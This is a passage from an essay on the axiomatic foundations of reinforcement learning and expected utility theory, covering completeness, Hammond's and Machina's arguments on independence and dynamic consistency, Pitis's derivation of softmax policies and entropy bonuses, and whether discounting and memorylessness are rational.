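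In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann criticised completeness for demanding too much of the person with the preferences, and worked out what remains of expected utility theory without it. Roughly, some utility function still gives a higher expected value to whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers, but a higher expected value no longer implies a preference. Suppose a designer prefers one plan to another only if it scores higher for both happiness and justice. Weighting the two scores equally respects all these preferences, and so does giving happiness three times the weight of justice. The two weightings disagree only about pairs of plans the designer does not rank. An MDP needs a single reward, so someone has to choose the weights, and the designer's preferences do not determine them.

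Abel, Ho and Anna Harutyunyan address this problem in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, using the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that seem impossible to compare. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. The paper applies this point to comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast. It recommends that designers keep using rewards, but stay aware of what the axioms exclude and open to other ways of describing goals.

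Chang's observation is less of a problem for tasks than for general rationality, because a task often supplies the respect in which to compare two things. If the purpose of a holiday is to recover from an illness, a doctor may be able to rank the mountains and the sea. A rational agent in general has no single purpose of this kind, so a defender of completeness needs another argument.

The usual argument for completeness is that someone who cannot compare certain options can be led into a losing trade. Suppose someone has booked a mountain holiday with a free dinner and cannot compare it with a seaside holiday, so they accept a swap. They also cannot compare the seaside holiday with the mountain holiday without the dinner, so they accept a second swap. They end up with the holiday they first booked, minus the dinner.

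Unlike the shopper, this person had no preference for either swap and could have refused both. They can also protect themselves by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already given up. Having given up the mountains with dinner, they would then refuse the mountains without it. Someone with the same preferences who had received the seaside holiday as a gift could accept that swap, so the choice depends on the person's past as well as their preferences and current holiday. The argument therefore shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences needs a memory, but it doesn't show that the agent is irrational.

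### Hammond's argument for independence

The economist Peter Hammond tried to derive both completeness and independence from more basic principles. In the opening of his 1988 paper, quoted by the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond calls it an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts are valued by their consequences. He thought much of the controversy over the axioms would end once people saw what this hypothesis implied.

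Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, considers a rule that identifies the acceptable options at every choice point in a decision tree. The rule must always accept at least one option. He assumes:

- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- Consistency: in the part of a tree that still lies ahead, the rule accepts the same options as it would if that part were the whole tree.
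- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree whose consequences belong to a given set.

To derive independence, suppose the agent would choose L over M if these were its only options. In one decision tree, a chance event gives it N with probability 1 − p and otherwise lets it choose between L and M. By consistency, it will choose L, so overall it faces the lottery pL + (1−p)N. In a second tree, the agent must choose between pL + (1−p)N and pM + (1−p)N before the chance event. The same lotteries are achievable in both trees, so by consequentialism it must choose pL + (1−p)N here too.

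The premises also rule out the gaps in the holidaymaker's preferences. If offered all three holidays, the holidaymaker would accept the sea or the mountains with dinner, but not the mountains without dinner. If offered only the sea and the mountains without dinner, they would accept either. Suppose they can take the mountains with dinner now, or wait and choose between the other two. By consistency, the mountains without dinner are acceptable if the holidaymaker waits, but by consequentialism that option is unacceptable, because a better version was available. The rule that protected the holidaymaker from the losing trade violates consistency, since it depends on what they turned down earlier.

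A commenter on Vasco Grilo's 2026 summary of Hammond's paper objected that the theorem concerns how we can represent behaviour, while the question is whether our preferences should be complete when we compare options. The holidaymaker could satisfy Hammond's premises by always choosing the sea over either mountain holiday. Their choices would then look complete even though they still had no opinion about which holiday was better.

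Hammond obtains expected utility by adding the premise that acceptable behaviour changes continuously as the odds change. Because he assumes continuity separately, his argument does not show that an agent that puts safety strictly first is irrational. In later work, he started from the avoidance of regrettable consequences and again derived completeness, transitivity and independence.

### Machina's reply

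The economist Mark Machina rejected the idea that an agent should treat what remains of a decision tree as if it were the whole tree. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he argued that an agent whose preferences violate independence may care about risks it has already borne, even if they did not materialize.

In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to one of them outright. Like the robot that tosses a coin between Alice and Bob, she violates independence. Suppose she values a plan by adding the square roots of each child's chance of getting the treat.

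| Plan | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| give it to Abigail | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| toss once | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| toss, and toss again if Abigail wins | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.37 |

In Machina's example, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat, and Abigail wins. Benjamin asks for another toss. He argues that a minute ago his mother preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and she has the same options now. If the past is irrelevant, Benjamin is right, but then the loser of the next toss can use the same argument, and she will never hand over the treat. The mother answers that Benjamin has already had his chance.

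Her answer agrees with her original plan, because she initially valued tossing again if Abigail wins less than tossing once. She has no reason to change the plan, so nobody can exploit her by offering to change it. A mother who ignored past tosses and foresaw the endless tossing would do better to give the treat to one child immediately, but she would get a value of 1 instead of 1.41.

Etchart-Vincent states the general result for agents that have complete, transitive and continuous preferences and treat a lottery in several stages as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds. If such an agent ignores the past, it is dynamically consistent exactly when it satisfies independence. An agent that violates independence can still be dynamically consistent by taking the past into account, as the mother does.

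Hammond can reply that, in his framework, anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of the consequences, including how the agent reached the decision. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different consequence from "Abigail gets the treat", and the mother satisfies all his premises. This defends consequentialism, but it also means that consequentialism excludes very little. The same problem arises when a modeller may add anything to the state.

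Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, test Machina's defence on a harder case. A decision maker can give a good to Robbie, or toss a coin to choose between two other people at a small cost to whoever receives it. If the cost is 5 per cent of the good and we value chances by their square roots as before, the toss is worth 0.95 × 1.41, about 1.34, against 1 for giving the good to Robbie. But once the coin has landed, the winner would get only 0.95 of the good, whereas Robbie could still be given all of it, so carrying out the plan now seems wasteful.

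Bradley and Stefánsson reply that having a fair chance benefits both people in the toss, however the coin lands. Giving the good to Robbie afterwards would remove that benefit, because neither would have had a real chance. The decision maker therefore has a reason to honour the toss even after seeing the result.

Other violations of independence lack such a reason. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* mentions the Allais paradox, a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In one version, an agent has an 89 per cent chance of receiving a sum X. Otherwise, it chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Many people would take the certain million if X is $1 million, because they are then sure to become millionaires, but would gamble if X is zero. By the time they choose, they have already missed out on X. Someone might still care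 how much X was, because losing a guaranteed million would be bitterly disappointing. But nobody has a claim on them like the one Abigail has on her mother after winning the toss.

Bradley and Stefánsson themselves do not recommend sticking to the plan in every case. In their example, people bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because they like to know the odds. Suppose they will learn whether the ball is green before they choose between red and black. If it is not green, they face the same choice in both cases, so someone who ignores the past cannot stick to the plan of choosing red in the first case and black in the second. Sticking to it anyway would mean disregarding what they had learned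 about the odds.

For this case, they instead question whether choosing after the news is the same problem as choosing a bet now. Hill (2020) likewise argues that economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better version does not conflict with such preferences. The dispute matters less for a standard MDP, where the agent knows the transition probabilities, than for a learner that does not know them.

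### Chance, choice and the value of options

Independence raises a different problem when an agent makes some of its choices at random. Many learning programs use a softmax policy, which gives better actions a higher probability:

π(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Here Q(a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing, and the sum is over all available actions b. The number β > 0 controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, the agent chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time when β = 1 and 99 per cent when β = 5.

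Programs that use this policy often also add an "entropy bonus" to the value of a state:

V = Σ π(a)Q(a) + (1/β)H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The entropy H is larger when the agent spreads its choices more evenly. With β = 1 and two actions worth 10 each, the bonus is ln 2, so the state is worth about 10.69. But under independence, a coin toss between two prospects worth 10 is worth 10. The bonus therefore violates independence, the axiom that justifies taking expectations.

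Pitis proposed in 2026 to remove the conflict by applying independence only to chance. In this approach, the agent ranks lotteries over deterministic plans, and any randomness within a plan comes from the environment. The axiom does not cover the agent's own random choices. Pitis argues that choosing an action can be worth more than having a lottery impose it, because an agent with a choice can still adapt. Four conditions govern these choices instead:

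- Policy IIA: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. (IIA stands for "independence of irrelevant alternatives", since other available actions do not affect the ratio.)
- Value IIA: the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
- Policy monotonicity: a better action has a higher probability.
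- Value monotonicity: improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

The theorem is for finite problems with at least three actions and discount factors bounded below 1. It assumes the vNM axioms for chance, dynamic consistency, and that the agent averages over the next states in the usual way even when it will choose at random there. The agent then satisfies the four conditions if and only if, for some β > 0, it follows the softmax policy and its values satisfy

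V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s,a))
Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)E[V(s′)]

This is called the soft Bellman equation, and its V is the same as the value with the entropy bonus.

The proof first derives the softmax policy. By Policy IIA, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is a function ψ of the difference in their values. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the third is the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials.

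The main step derives the bonus. Let f(p) be the value the agent loses when it can no longer take an action that it chose with probability p. If there are two actions, worth q₁ and q₂, removing either one leaves the value of the other, so

V = q₁ + f(π₂) = q₂ + f(π₁)

Rearranging this and using the softmax policy gives

f(π₁) − f(π₂) = q₁ − q₂ = (1/β) ln(π₁/π₂)

A second equation comes from starting with one action and adding two others, since the total value must be the same whichever we add first. Pitis proves that only f(p) = −(1/β) ln(1 − p) satisfies both equations. With β = 1, for example, losing one of two equally good actions lowers the value by about 0.69, and losing one of three lowers it by about 0.41. Adding up the contributions of all the actions gives the formula for V.

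Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. It fails if the agent averages the values of its actions. If all actions are equally good, removing one leaves that average unchanged whether there are two actions or ten, even though each action's probability is 1/2 in the first case and 1/10 in the second. So anyone who sees no value in extra copies of an equally good option can reject the axiom that produces the bonus.

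The standard Bellman equation for the best policy violates a different condition, policy monotonicity, because an agent that always takes the best action gives the second-best and worst actions the same probability, zero. This is a weak reason to call the agent irrational, since an agent that knows the values of its actions has no obvious need to choose the second-best one. Pitis also proves that the softmax agent's expected reward never falls as β rises. He treats the choice between the two equations as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose, and acknowledges that the theorem gives no reason why it should.

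Duplicate options weaken the case for both the policy and the bonus. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase one another. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases a total probability of about 91 per cent. With β = 1, the bonus is ln 11, or about 2.40. If the ten paraphrases counted as one reply, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Rewording a reply should not make the decision more valuable, so Pitis suggests grouping similar actions before applying the conditions.

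The axioms also do not determine β. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the policy unchanged, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

The theorem shows that the ordinary Bellman equation for a randomised policy depends on which randomness the independence axiom covers. In 2019 Pitis treated such a policy as a lottery over plans, so the axiom covered the agent's own choices as well as chance. If the axiom covers only chance, further axioms are needed to determine the value of a random choice.

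### Promises, gratitude and fairness

Even if Hammond's argument succeeds, it supports only expected utility, so memorylessness needs a separate defence. The diner who likes variety satisfies all of Hammond's premises when the consequences are complete histories. Fish after fish is then a different consequence from fish after meat, so consistency does not require the diner to treat them alike.

Ignoring past costs often sounds like good advice. Someone who has paid to see a bad film should leave if they would enjoy the rest of the evening more elsewhere, because they cannot get the ticket price back.

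But other past events do give people reasons. Suppose you made a promise to a friend who has since died, nobody else knows about it, and breaking it would harm no one. An agent that ignores the past would rank its options as if it had never promised anything. Or suppose two neighbours need a lift to the station, you have room for only one, and one of them drove you to hospital last year. Many people would think gratitude a good reason to choose that neighbour, even if the other would benefit slightly more. Fairness gives Machina's mother a similar reason.

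A defender of memorylessness can include the promise, the favour and the coin toss in the state. But a filmgoer could include the ticket price too. As with the diner and the shopper, the condition therefore does not settle which past events should count.

The case for dynamic consistency is stronger, but it does not carry over to memorylessness. The mother who tosses once remembers the past and keeps to her plan, while the agent that puts off work every day ignores what it has done before and breaks its plan every morning. So an argument against breaking plans gives the mother no reason to forget the toss.

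An agent that ignores the past has practical advantages. Etchart-Vincent points out that an agent like the mother cannot simply plan backwards from the end, and may have to compare an enormous number of complete plans. This difficulty may justify building a memoryless machine for a particular task, but it does not make gratitude irrational.

### Why the rate should be constant

Whether the discount factor is constant depends partly on how the modeller divides up time. Suppose the can-collecting robot gives the future 1 per cent less weight for each minute of delay. Searching takes ten minutes and recharging takes an hour. If each action counts as one step, the discount factor is about 0.90 for searching and 0.55 for recharging. If each minute counts as one step, the factor is always 0.99. The robot's preferences are the same in both models, but they satisfy the axiom of a single γ only in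 the second. Pitis compares this to the difference between monthly and annual interest rates.

A requirement of rationality should not depend on the length of a step. A defender could instead require a constant discount rate per minute or year. The robot would satisfy this requirement, but Pitis's cliff walker would still violate it if all steps took the same time, because the walker discounts at different rates on different paths.

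None of the coherence arguments shows that the walker is making a mistake. The walker satisfies all seven of Pitis's axioms, as well as memorylessness, so someone who thinks a changing discount factor is irrational has to object to the walker's preferences themselves.

The axioms also do not fix the size of the discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per year and another with 0.99 can both satisfy all of them. This is not in itself a flaw, since the vNM axioms do not determine how much anyone should like apples either, but it means that we cannot tell from coherence alone whether an agent is too impatient. Ramsey argued on ethical grounds that planners should not discount for time alone.

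An interest rate or a risk of death can determine an agent's discount rate, but the discount rate stays constant only while that interest rate or risk does. Neither can therefore justify a constant discount rate for every agent.

### What a general justification must show

To justify the MDP as a model of general rationality, a derivation would have to pass four tests:

1. Its axioms should concern comparisons that the agent can meaningfully make. The can-collecting robot cannot recharge a low battery at every step for ever, and no cliff walker chooses a starting path, except behind a veil of ignorance. Anyone who uses such comparisons in a proof needs to explain what they mean and why the agent should have an opinion about them.
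2. Each axiom should have force for an agent that does not already accept the conclusion. The shopper has a reason to avoid cycles, because cycles cost money and bring nothing in return. An impatient agent whose discount factor varies has no comparable reason to accept an axiom that requires a single γ.
3. The derivation should arrive at an expected sum of rewards with a constant discount factor. Hammond's premises allow any utility function over complete histories, and Pitis's axioms of 2019 allow the discount factor to vary with the state and action. Both classes include the MDP, but a justification of the whole class does not favour the MDP over its other members.
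4. The modeller should fix what belongs in the state before checking whether the result is an MDP. Otherwise, every promise, favour or previous meal that causes trouble can go into the state afterwards, and the derivation cannot fail.

It is difficult to pass all four tests at once, because if an axiom is strong enough to exclude the cliff walker, the walker has no evident reason to accept it.
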